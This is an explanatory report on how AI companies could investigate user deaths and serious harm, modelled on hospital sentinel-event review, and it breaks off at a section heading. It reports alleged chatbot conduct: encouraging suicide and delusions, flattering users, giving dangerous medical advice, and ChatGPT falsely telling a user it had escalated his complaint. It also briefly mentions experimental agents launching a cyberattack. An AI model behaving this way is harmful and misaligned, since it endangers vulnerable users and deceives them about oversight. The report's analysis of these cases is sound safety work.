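# Learning from individual harm incidents in deployed AI systems

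## Serious harm to users and how AI developers respond to it now

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some of them are very young, mentally ill or in crisis. Some users have died or suffered severe harm after long conversations with a chatbot. A company that learns of such a death can pass the matter to its lawyers and give reporters a statement. It can also respond roughly as a good hospital responds to the unexpected death of a patient, by collecting the records, working out what happened, asking which features of its product and procedures made the outcome more likely, changing them, and checking later whether the changes helped.

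A *serious user-harm incident* is an event in which a user of an AI system dies or suffers severe or permanent harm, and to which the system may have contributed. The definition includes "may" because an inquiry can start without proof that the system contributed. Finding that out is one purpose of the inquiry, and a suicide never has a single cause. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused such harm but did not, such as when a chatbot responds badly to someone in crisis, who then closes the app and calls a friend.

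*Root cause analysis* (RCA) is a structured inquiry that traces an event back to the system conditions that made it possible. A *blameless review* examines how the system led people (at an AI company, engineers, policy staff and moderators) to act as they did, and managers do not use it to punish them. An *outcome measure* is a count of what happened to people, such as deaths or hospital admissions. The number of users who saw a crisis message is not an outcome measure, because it shows only that a safeguard ran.

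### Whether harm that nearly happened counts

Official and unofficial definitions of an AI incident disagree about whether near misses count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, excludes near misses because its definition requires that the system "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm, such as injury to someone's health. The EU AI Act excludes them too, since it defines a "serious incident" in nearly the same words, with death and serious harm to health listed first.

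So the AI Incident Database could include the case of the person who rang a friend, if anyone outside the company heard of the conversation, but it would not count as an incident under the OECD and EU definitions. Laws can cover events in which nobody is hurt. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, does this for certain deceptive behaviour by a model towards its own developer. Its other categories are stolen model weights, catastrophic risk and loss of control, and a conversation that precedes a suicide does not obviously fit any of them.

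The narrow definitions are defensible because they trigger legal duties, and a duty to report every answer that might have hurt someone would overwhelm regulators. That reason doesn't apply to a company choosing what to study internally. Near misses are probably far more common than deaths, and the person is still alive to explain what helped. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields routinely track near misses as part of detecting incidents, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

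AI incidents also raise a counting problem that hospitals rarely face, which is whether to record one incident or many when a model harms many people in the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, dated October 2025, is a single entry covering OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users each week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Showing these signs in a conversation is not the same as being injured, and many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT, but the estimate gives some idea of how many vulnerable people one product reaches.

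### Lawsuits and state actions

Most of what the public knows about individual cases comes from lawsuits, so it is one side's account and has not yet been tested in court. Many of these cases concern suicide. In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. According to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), Carrier alleges that Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's safety systems never flagged the conversations for human review. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. It said that the version Alice used is no longer available and that it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in acute situations.

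In October the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April, also sued. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, had sued in 2025. Two users who survived, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege in their own suits that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents them, announced their suits together with the Habib family's.

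Some claims involve physical illness. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. A Florida pastor alleges that the chatbot's medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He survived, but such an event would still qualify as a serious user-harm incident. OpenAI's statement in its reply to Carrier that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" is also relevant to these suits.

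The latest count, from 1 December 2026, is 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In June, Carrier's lawyers had put the number at 18. Those 18 already included suits by families of people who had attempted suicide, so neither figure covers only wrongful-death suits (civil claims that a defendant's fault led to someone's death). The number of deaths at issue is therefore below 33, but neither count lists deaths separately.

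The lawsuits are an even less reliable measure of how often such harm happens, because a family must first find the conversations, suspect a connection and reach a lawyer. The Habibs did this from Lebanon, after what they say were three months without information from the investigation there.

OpenAI is now the main defendant, but it was not the first. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where users talk with chatbot personas, faced a wrongful-death suit in 2024 after a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed some of its technology, settled with the families who had sued them (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, a father filed a wrongful-death suit against Google over its own chatbot, Gemini (Axios, *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026).

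State governments have mostly responded through consumer protection law. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. The state alleges that the company marketed the chatbot as safe for young users while it exposed minors to sexual content and self-harm material (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). The company has since restricted minors' access to some features and has filed for bankruptcy.

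Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when its Attorney General filed a *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June. Later that month, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) that several states had subpoenaed the company as part of an inquiry into user safety. OpenAI said that it would respond "constructively" and already had protective measures.

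Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in separate courts with the same counsel, and the complaints share large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about products that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

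Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for at least $2.035 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). At least 11 states have now sued OpenAI over harm to users. This count excludes California's November suit because the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental agents launched on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face.

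These state cases may cost OpenAI a great deal of money without establishing what happened to any one person. The states mainly allege that the company misled parents and the public about safety, which they can try to prove from marketing, internal documents and product tests. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit.

### What companies do after a death

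OpenAI's public replies vary little from case to case. Its answer to Carrier expressed sympathy, noted that the old version had been withdrawn, and said in general terms that safeguards had improved. It told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as quoted in Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Five weeks later, a spokesperson gave Oregon a nearly identical statement.

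Withdrawing the old version of a model ends people's exposure to it but does not show whether its successor would behave any better in the same conversation. A company that has kept the conversation can test this by running it through the new model. OpenAI did not mention such a test in its reply to Carrier.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT's default model, meant to help it recognise and support people in distress. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls and stricter safeguards. Oregon alleges that young users can easily get round the safeguards, and that the teen version did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Anyone with access to the product can test whether the safeguards work in these cases.

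According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a future buyer could reverse them. A sale could also transfer the private conversations the company holds, which an investigator would need.

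OpenAI argues in court that ChatGPT is a service. If judges agree, product liability law, which has stricter standards, would not apply. In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The victims were people other than the user, so the case falls outside the definition of a user-harm incident, but the argument shows why a company's lawyers might fear an honest internal review. A finding that staff could have spotted the danger would help a plaintiff. Settlement avoids this problem by ending the case before trial, but it can leave the public with little information. When Character.AI and Google settled, Character.AI and the families' lawyers declined to comment to Fortune.

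None of these statements, product announcements and legal arguments is a review of an individual death. Such a review would describe what the user and the chatbot wrote, which safeguards ran and which did not, what the company concluded about its own role, and what it changed as a result. The AI Incident Database labels OpenAI's October 2025 announcement a "post-incident response", but the announcement explains how the company improved a model and does not examine a particular case. OpenAI is familiar with the format, since it has published post-mortems of faulty model updates.

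Carrier's allegations suggest specific questions, such as whether any classifier (an automated filter that scores messages for risk) flagged Alice's messages and, if one did, why no person looked at them. OpenAI might be able to answer both from its logs, and the answers would be useful whoever wins the lawsuit.

### Why hospitals, and where the comparison strains

Hospitals have dealt with similar situations for decades. A patient dies, sometimes by suicide, the family may sue, and staff still have to learn enough to protect the next patient. Hospitals have set procedures for such events, critics have challenged those procedures in detail, and researchers have measured whether whole suicide prevention programmes worked. AI companies can learn from the disappointing results as well as the methods, but they differ from hospitals in several ways that affect almost every step of an investigation.

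A chatbot company has no clinical relationship with its users, who are account holders rather than patients. A hospital admits its patients, keeps their charts, and employs people with a duty of care who can visit them in their rooms or telephone the next day. Some chatbot products blur this distinction. Kentucky alleges that certain Character.AI personas called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors. Even so, an investigator at the company will usually have no medical history to compare with the user's last conversation, and no clinician who knew the person.

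AI companies also have far more users than hospitals have patients. If 300,000 users were in distress each week, a figure chosen only for illustration, a fault in the model that affected one in 10,000 of them would affect thirty people every week. A hospital can aim to review every sentinel event, which is a safety event that reaches a patient and results in death, severe harm or permanent harm. An AI company has to choose which cases to review, and it will not hear about most of the thirty unless it looks for them.

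A chatbot company knows very little about what happens to its users. Hospital staff learn of a death on their ward almost at once, but to a chatbot company, a user who has died looks much like one who has recovered, lost interest or moved to a competitor, because the messages stop in each case. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers may be unable to detect some incidents, and that they depend on reports from those affected. This also makes it hard to judge whether a remedy works. A company can count how often its new crisis message appears but have no measure of what happens to the users who see it.

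Incidents are also hard to investigate because the product changes every few weeks. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT at first pointed her daughter towards crisis services, and that its manner shifted as OpenAI updated it to sound more human. An investigator of such a claim has to establish which version was running on which date, and with which instructions and filters. The company may have replaced the model by the time the inquiry ends, and the finding may not hold for the new one.

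A chatbot company does have some advantages over a hospital. It may hold every word of the exchange, while hospital investigators depend heavily on notes and on the memories of shaken staff. It can also change its product for all users within days, while a hospital has to retrain its workforce. A bad change would spread just as fast, so there is good reason to test changes first.

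## How hospitals review a sentinel event

The Joint Commission is an independent nonprofit that sets standards for American healthcare and accredits more than 23,000 organisations and programmes. Hospitals care about accreditation partly because Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, accepts it as evidence that they meet its conditions for payment. In 1996 the Commission adopted a policy on what an accredited organisation must do after a patient dies or suffers serious harm. The current version, *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026), has been in force since January. It places strict requirements on a hospital's internal response, but its rules on whom the hospital must tell are lenient.

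### From the event to the follow-up

Staff first have to recognise that a sentinel event has happened. The definition covers a death from ten times the intended dose of a cancer drug, but excludes harm that comes mainly from the natural course of a patient's illness, such as a death from advanced cancer. The Joint Commission also lists events that always count, such as surgery on the wrong patient or the discharge of a baby to the wrong family. If a hospital is unsure whether an event meets the definition, it must presume the event is a patient safety event and analyse it. An AI company could usefully copy this rule, because most of its cases will be unclear at the start.

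A designated team then stabilises the patient, tells the patient and family what has happened, and supports both the family and the staff who were there. The Commission includes disclosure in the first of its required responses, ahead of the analysis, so a family does not have to wait for an explanation to learn that something went wrong. Staff also notify the organisation's leaders, and an investigation begins immediately.

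The hospital then has 45 business days to complete what the Commission calls a comprehensive systematic analysis and to write a corrective action plan. Most hospitals use a root cause analysis, but they may choose another method if it covers the questions in the Commission's published framework. The 45 days start on the day of the event or the day the hospital learns of it. An AI company would need to count from the day it learns of the event, since it may first hear of a death months later from a lawyer.

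If the hospital has reported the event, the Commission assigns a patient safety specialist, a clinician with a master's degree who has reviewed similar events before. The specialist decides whether the event meets the definition and later assesses the analysis and the plan, which must not name patients or staff. If the work is inadequate, the specialist explains why and the hospital gets another 15 business days to resubmit it. Once the specialist accepts the plan, the Commission and the hospital agree on how the hospital will show that the improvement has lasted. The Commission generally visits in person only when it sees a continuing and immediate threat to patients, and it bills the hospital for the visit.

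### Thorough, credible and acceptable

The specialist applies three tests, two to the analysis and one to the plan.

In a *thorough* analysis, the team keeps asking why at each step in the sequence of events until it reaches causes in the system. Suppose a nurse in an emergency department did not screen a patient for suicide risk. The team cannot stop at "the nurse forgot". It might find that the electronic form lets staff skip the screening page, and that managers had asked for this because the page slowed down admissions. The team must also examine every area relevant to that type of event and identify where a redesign might reduce the risk. It can conclude that no improvement is possible, but only after doing the analysis. The Joint Commission's recommended rules for wording causes include giving a preceding cause for any human error and counting a failure to act as a cause only where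 someone already had a duty to act.

A *credible* analysis uses validated information, contains no internal contradictions, covers all the potential causes, and explains any question that the team marked "not applicable". For the analysis to be credible, the team should also hear from whoever is responsible for the process, people who work close to it and, "when appropriate", a patient or family member. The Commission does not define "appropriate", so hospitals have a good deal of discretion. The case for involving the family seems strong after a suicide, because relatives may know how the person was in the last days at home and whether anyone had explained the discharge plan to them. It is stronger still for a chatbot company, which may know nothing about the user beyond the conversations.

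The team must also report to a senior leader or that leader's delegate. Leaders don't have to attend the meetings, but they should help decide on the actions or approve them. Otherwise, sensible recommendations may never reach anyone who controls a budget.

An *acceptable* plan identifies changes that would reduce the risk, or gives reasons for not making them. For the actions it proposes, the hospital must state who is responsible (by job title), when the work will happen, how it will evaluate the results and how it will sustain the change. It must also state at what point it will consider alternatives if the results miss their targets. At least one action must rank as intermediate or stronger on the action hierarchy, which ranks fixes by how little they depend on people remembering to do something.

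OpenAI's reply to Kristie Carrier, that it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses, would fail this last test because it includes no responsible person, date or target. However, OpenAI wrote the reply for reporters and may have a better plan internally.

### The measure of success

Hospitals usually follow up with a *measure of success*, a number used to check whether they are still doing what they promised. Ideally it is a fraction. If a hospital decides that a nurse will telephone every patient at risk of suicide within two days of discharge, the denominator is the number of such patients discharged and the numerator is the number called in time. If nurses call 51 of 60 patients in time, the hospital scores 85 per cent, which it compares with a level set beforehand.

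The hospital tracks this figure for at least 120 days and sends the result to the Joint Commission. If it misses the agreed level, the specialist can ask for another 120 days of data. Missing the level a second time or sending the figures more than 90 days late can affect the hospital's accreditation.

The telephone figure is a *process measure*, which tracks whether staff carried out a safeguard rather than what happened to patients. This is a reasonable compromise for a single hospital, which will see too few suicides in four months for a change in the number to be informative. A chatbot company could easily produce similar figures, such as the share of high-risk conversations that a trained person read within an hour. But because it has so many users, it has less reason to settle for process measures if it can find out what happened to those users.

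### Suicide and the seven-day window

A hospital can rarely prove that its care did or did not contribute to a suicide. The Joint Commission avoids that argument by using place and time to define which suicides are sentinel events. Until the end of 2023, a suicide counted if the patient was in a setting staffed around the clock or had left one within the previous 72 hours. In January 2024, the Commission extended the window to seven days after discharge from inpatient care or an emergency department. It also added people who were attending certain behavioural health services, such as day treatment and group homes, or had left them in the past seven days. The Commission made the change after reviewing the literature on when suicide risk is highest, according to its *Revised definition of suicide in Sentinel Event Policy*.

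The new definition seems to account for most of the latest rise in recorded suicides. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) records 122, up from 71 the year before. Of these, 64 came within seven days of discharge from a ward or emergency department, about a quarter of them on days four to seven. Another 22 people were enrolled in day treatment or intensive outpatient programmes. The deaths on days four to seven and those in the programmes add up to about 38, and most of them would not have counted under the old definition. Without these 38, the total would be about 84, not far above the 71 to 81 recorded in each of the previous four years. This is a rough calculation, because the review's subtotals don't quite add up.

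The definition will change again on 1 January 2027, when the Commission adopts a new list of 31 events that it shares with the National Quality Forum, an affiliated body that develops quality standards by consensus. Three of the events concern violence against staff. An event will qualify if it is serious, largely preventable and clearly tied to a patient's encounter with a healthcare provider. Doreen Donohue, who directs the Commission's Office of Quality and Patient Safety, told hospitals in a webinar that their core duties will stay the same (Joint Commission, 2026).

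The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) says the suicide item will cover deaths and all attempts, whatever the outcome. Reviewers should report an event even if they learn of it late. The guidance treats every suicide or attempt within the window as avoidable, so a hospital cannot skip the analysis by deciding that nothing could have prevented it.

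Self-harm without an intent to die will not count under this item. The experts who revised the list thought the term covered too many kinds of events, and that their causes could be hard to establish. An AI company should be wary of copying this exclusion, because intent is hard to judge from a chat log and a severe or permanent injury is a serious user-harm incident whatever the person intended.

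The new list also covers virtual care, including telehealth and remote monitoring. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum count contact by telephone, email and other electronic means as a patient encounter, even if the communication isn't in real time, and they give a telehealth appointment as an example in the suicide guidance. The telehealth edition of the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) already has the seven-day window and the 45-day deadline, so this is a smaller change than it may seem.

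An event can therefore qualify even if the care took place in writing and at a distance, as long as the patient was dealing with a healthcare provider to get care or an assessment. A patient assessed by a clinic's chatbot would probably meet that condition. Someone who asks ChatGPT the same questions at home would not, because no healthcare provider is involved.

A company that wanted its own time window would also need a different starting point, because chatbot users have no discharge date. It could count from the last conversation, but each new conversation would restart the window, so it would never end for someone who talks to the chatbot every day.

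### What is compulsory and what can cost accreditation

Accredited organisations must analyse every sentinel event. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to report these events to it but doesn't require it. The National Quality Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that this reporting will remain voluntary in 2027. State law can be stricter. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia have statutes, regulations or policies on reporting events from the Forum's list. In Maine, the law requires facilities to report sentinel events, and the Maine Division of Licensing and Certification shares the combined data with the legislature and the public.

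A sentinel event does not itself affect a hospital's accreditation, but failing to respond properly can. A hospital puts its accreditation at risk if it misses its measure of success, reports an event but submits no analysis within 45 days after the deadline, or submits a second analysis that is still unacceptable. This gives hospitals less reason to hide deaths, because they are penalized for failing to learn from them.

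This arrangement has a large gap, though, because the compulsory part of the policy depends heavily on the hospital's own discipline. The Joint Commission instructs the surveyors who inspect hospitals not to search for sentinel events or ask about those already reported. Surveyors look at how the hospital responds to such events in general, and they can recommend an improvement if an analysis is overdue, but they don't judge the quality of the analysis. If a hospital never reports an event, the Commission's specialists may never see its analysis.

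### Choosing cases and forming the team

For more detailed guidance, the Commission refers hospitals to *RCA²: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, which the National Patient Safety Foundation published in 2015. The authors added the second A, for "actions", because they thought too many reviews ended with a report and no action.

Under RCA², hospitals select cases by risk, not only by the harm that occurred. Staff rate how severe the harm was or could plausibly have been, and how likely the event is to recur. A matrix combines the two ratings into a priority score. A near miss that could easily have killed someone may therefore rank above a minor injury that is unlikely to recur. The hospital sets the scoring rules in advance, which makes it harder for a manager to drop an embarrassing case.

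RCA² recommends a team of four to six people, including a leader trained in the method, people who know the process under review, and someone unfamiliar with it who will question what the experts take for granted. It also suggests adding a patient representative who has no connection with the event. The team interviews the staff who were directly involved, as well as the affected patient and family, but does not include them as members. They have information the team needs, but also a personal stake in what it concludes. For an AI company, this would mean interviewing the engineers who built the safeguard that failed without letting them write the findings.

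### Why the annual counts are not rates

The Commission keeps anonymised results from these analyses in its Sentinel Event Database, which it uses to issue alerts and set national safety goals. The latest published figures are for 2024, when the Commission received 1,575 reports, 12 per cent more than in 2023. Falls accounted for 776 of the reports, and suicide was the largest category among the 332 deaths.

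The database is most useful for its information on contributing factors. For the 122 suicides, the Joint Commission counted 1,001 factors, or about eight per death. The most common, a lack of shared understanding among the care team, made up only 9 per cent of the total. In a few cases the reviewers could not identify any contributing factor. An AI company should expect some of its own reviews to end the same way.

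These figures cannot show how often sentinel events happen. Calculating a rate requires a reasonably complete count of events and a measure of how much care patients received, and the Commission's totals provide neither. The Commission says its data cover only a small portion of actual sentinel events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *11 most common sentinel events in 2024*. Even if every report had come from a different organisation, more than 21,000 of the accredited organisations and programmes would have reported nothing that year.

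Trends are no more reliable. Annual totals stayed between 809 and 933 from 2013 to 2020, then jumped to 1,208 in 2021 and kept rising overall. The rise could reflect more dangerous care or a greater willingness among hospitals to report, and the totals alone can't show which. Reports from sources other than the organisation itself also fell from 285 in 2013 to 15 in 2024. The Joint Commission's *Now available*, which introduced the 2023 figures, lists these sources as patients and their families, current or former employees, and anonymous informants.

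Pennsylvania's data show why it helps to measure reports against the amount of care delivered. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2026) received 326,672 reports in 2025. This total includes less serious incidents, so it is not comparable with the Commission's. The number of reports rose by 3.6 per cent, but the preliminary rate for hospitals fell by 0.5 to 32.0 per 1,000 patient days, presumably because hospitals delivered more care. Someone who saw only the total would have concluded that patient safety was getting worse. However, the rate counts only reported incidents, so a hospital could lower it by reporting fewer of them.

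OpenAI can measure how much people use ChatGPT, so it could supply a precise denominator, but it has no reliable count of people who were harmed.

### What depends on the accreditor

An AI company could voluntarily adopt the 45-day deadline, the three tests and the measure of success, and hire an experienced patient safety specialist to read its analyses. But it could ignore the specialist's objections, whereas a hospital that ignores the Commission's may lose its accreditation. AI companies have no accreditor that can reject a weak analysis of a user's death or check four months later whether the promised change is still in place.

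The Joint Commission can promise a hospital that a sentinel event alone will not count against it, because the Commission makes the accreditation decision. No one can offer the same assurance to an AI company, such as one that reports a death to a state attorney general.

AI companies would also find it difficult to pool cases. A hospital that has never had a particular kind of event can learn from the Commission's alerts, which draw on confidential analyses from many other hospitals. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI each see mainly their own cases. The AI Incident Database collects public information, which rarely includes a company's internal findings.

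Families would also lose a way to get a case examined. The National Quality Forum advises relatives who suspect a serious event to speak to the care team, then to a safety leader or patient advocate at the hospital. It then advises them to file a formal complaint with the hospital or an outside body, such as the Joint Commission or the state health department. A chatbot user's family can write to the company but has no accreditor to turn to if the company does not answer.

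The Joint Commission has recently moved into AI with a certification programme. In *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), the Commission's leaders say the programme should work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics. These organisations use AI in providing care, but most of the people in the lawsuits against OpenAI were using ChatGPT on their own.

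## Finding incidents and choosing which to investigate

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). These emails were OpenAI's first warning that the chatbot was affecting some users badly, and Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's existing investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

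OpenAI has since started searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. It cannot learn from these searches who has died, so it also depends on people outside the company, who often find out late and may not think to tell a chatbot developer.

### How a company hears of a harm

Classifiers are the fastest channel because they can score a message within seconds. In the usual arrangement described by Sidhu and colleagues, quick filters run during the conversation, slower classifiers re-examine what the filters flag, and other monitors periodically search the stored logs. All of them work from text, so they miss people who hide their intentions. OpenAI has acknowledged that content it meant to block sometimes gets through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. The company also says that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation.

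The best figure on how much automated monitoring misses comes from production incidents in cloud services rather than incidents of harm to individuals. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, and monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 per cent.

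These incidents were service failures. Of the high-severity cases the researchers examined closely, about half involved degraded performance, 35.7 per cent were failed deployments and 14.5 per cent were invalid outputs, a group that includes faulty content filters. The 38.3 per cent therefore does not estimate what share of injured users a chatbot company overlooks. Monitors probably miss a larger share of those, because a typical monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4 per cent of requests failed within an hour, and a fluent, harmful answer to a vulnerable person does not register as a failed request.

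Chen and colleagues also found that incidents reported by people took longer to fix than those detected by monitors. Monitoring alerts often identify the service at fault and link to a troubleshooting guide. A bereaved parent who writes to a chatbot company will not name the model version or the safeguard that failed, so the company needs one team that accepts every such report and finds out who should handle it.

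When a classifier flags a conversation, a person may read it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. For users who may harm themselves, the policy describes crisis resources in the chat, alerts to parents who have linked their accounts, and a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

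The public knows little about the reviewers. In August 2025, OpenAI said that a "small team" handles threats to others, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to go through. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight of automated tools but gives no headcount.

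OpenAI's staff can also notice a problem before any user does. In April 2025, the company tested several updates on some users. People came back to one version most often, which counted as a success by usage, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone considered it too flattering. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it two days later after complaints, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

Users and relatives know things that no log contains, but they have to suspect the chatbot and then find someone at the company who will listen. ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks in a delusion, lasting nearly a month, that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it replied that it was escalating the matter for internal review. Adler (2025) explains in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that this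 was false. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's human support staff about the "severe psychological impact". Futurism reports that they sent generic messages, including advice on changing the name that ChatGPT used for him.

Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's side of the conversation. Nobody outside the company knows whether the tools flagged it at the time. If they did, OpenAI had an automated warning and a first-hand complaint about the same conversation and failed to connect them.

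One simple part of the remedy is a report form with an option for "this conversation harmed me or someone I know" and a person who reads those reports. The reporting system described in OpenAI's EU letter sorts complaints by type of content violation, which is poorly suited to a parent who wants to report a death.

Relatives may also not know that the conversations exist. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025, had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her mother, Laura Reiley, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. OpenAI said it continues to strengthen its safeguards with clinicians, according to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*.

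Parental alerts could bring in earlier reports, because a parent who receives an alert can tell the company what happened next. But the alerts have to work, and in October a report found that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

Police and coroners, the officials who inquire into unexpected deaths, may take weeks or months to contact a company, and will do so only if they find the conversations and think them relevant. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for user content in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. These totals don't separate deaths from other matters. But 146 requests is about six a week, so one employee could check each one and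 open a case if it involves a death or serious injury.

OpenAI also contacts the police itself. It says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gives no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A referral won't help OpenAI learn about outcomes unless the police report back.

Sometimes the company detects a danger, and the dispute is over what it did next. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, lawsuits alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team had overruled recommendations to alert the police about the alleged shooter. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. Although this case concerns harm to others, an inquiry into a user's death should also establish who saw a warning and who decided how to respond.

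Journalists can find cases that a company has missed. By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at *The New York Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. But reporters prefer striking stories and depend on people who are willing to talk.

Lawsuits can produce far more documents, but they come even later. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued in August, the same month OpenAI replaced the default model.

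### How many users would die anyway

Among a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users, many will die by suicide even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone's risk. Fortune (2025) reports a World Health Organization count of about 720,000 suicides a year worldwide, which is roughly 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year, or about 1,700 a week.

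ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). This gives about 81,000 expected suicides among users a year, or 1,550 a week. In a 2025 interview, Altman estimated 1,500 a week by assuming that a tenth of the 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week used ChatGPT.

The 900 million are people who used ChatGPT in a given week, so the 1,550 are roughly the users who would die by suicide within seven days of their last conversation. Hospitals use the same seven-day window after discharge. The estimate assumes that suicidal people are as likely as anyone else to use ChatGPT. The number is higher if they are more likely to use it and lower if they are less likely.

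The estimate also depends on users' ages. The worldwide rate includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide and mostly don't use ChatGPT. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Excluding them raises the rate to nearly 12 per 100,000 and the estimate for 900 million users to about 105,000 deaths a year. However, many users are young adults, and in many countries suicide rates are higher among older people, which would lower the estimate.

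The expected number of suicides also depends on where users live. Among a hundred million users, we would expect 15,000 suicides a year if they lived in countries with a rate of 15 per 100,000, but 5,000 if the rate were 5. OpenAI knows roughly where its users live and how old they are, so it could multiply the number of users in each country and age group by that group's suicide rate and add up the results. This would give a much better estimate than a single worldwide rate.

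With so many expected deaths, a suicide after heavy use of ChatGPT is not in itself evidence that the product raised anyone's risk. The small number of known cases is not evidence of safety either. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1 per cent, about 800 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the difference in a total of 81,000. A 1 per cent fall would be just as hard to notice. Investigating a single death cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate, but it can establish whether the chatbot replied badly and why.

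### How many users talk about suicide

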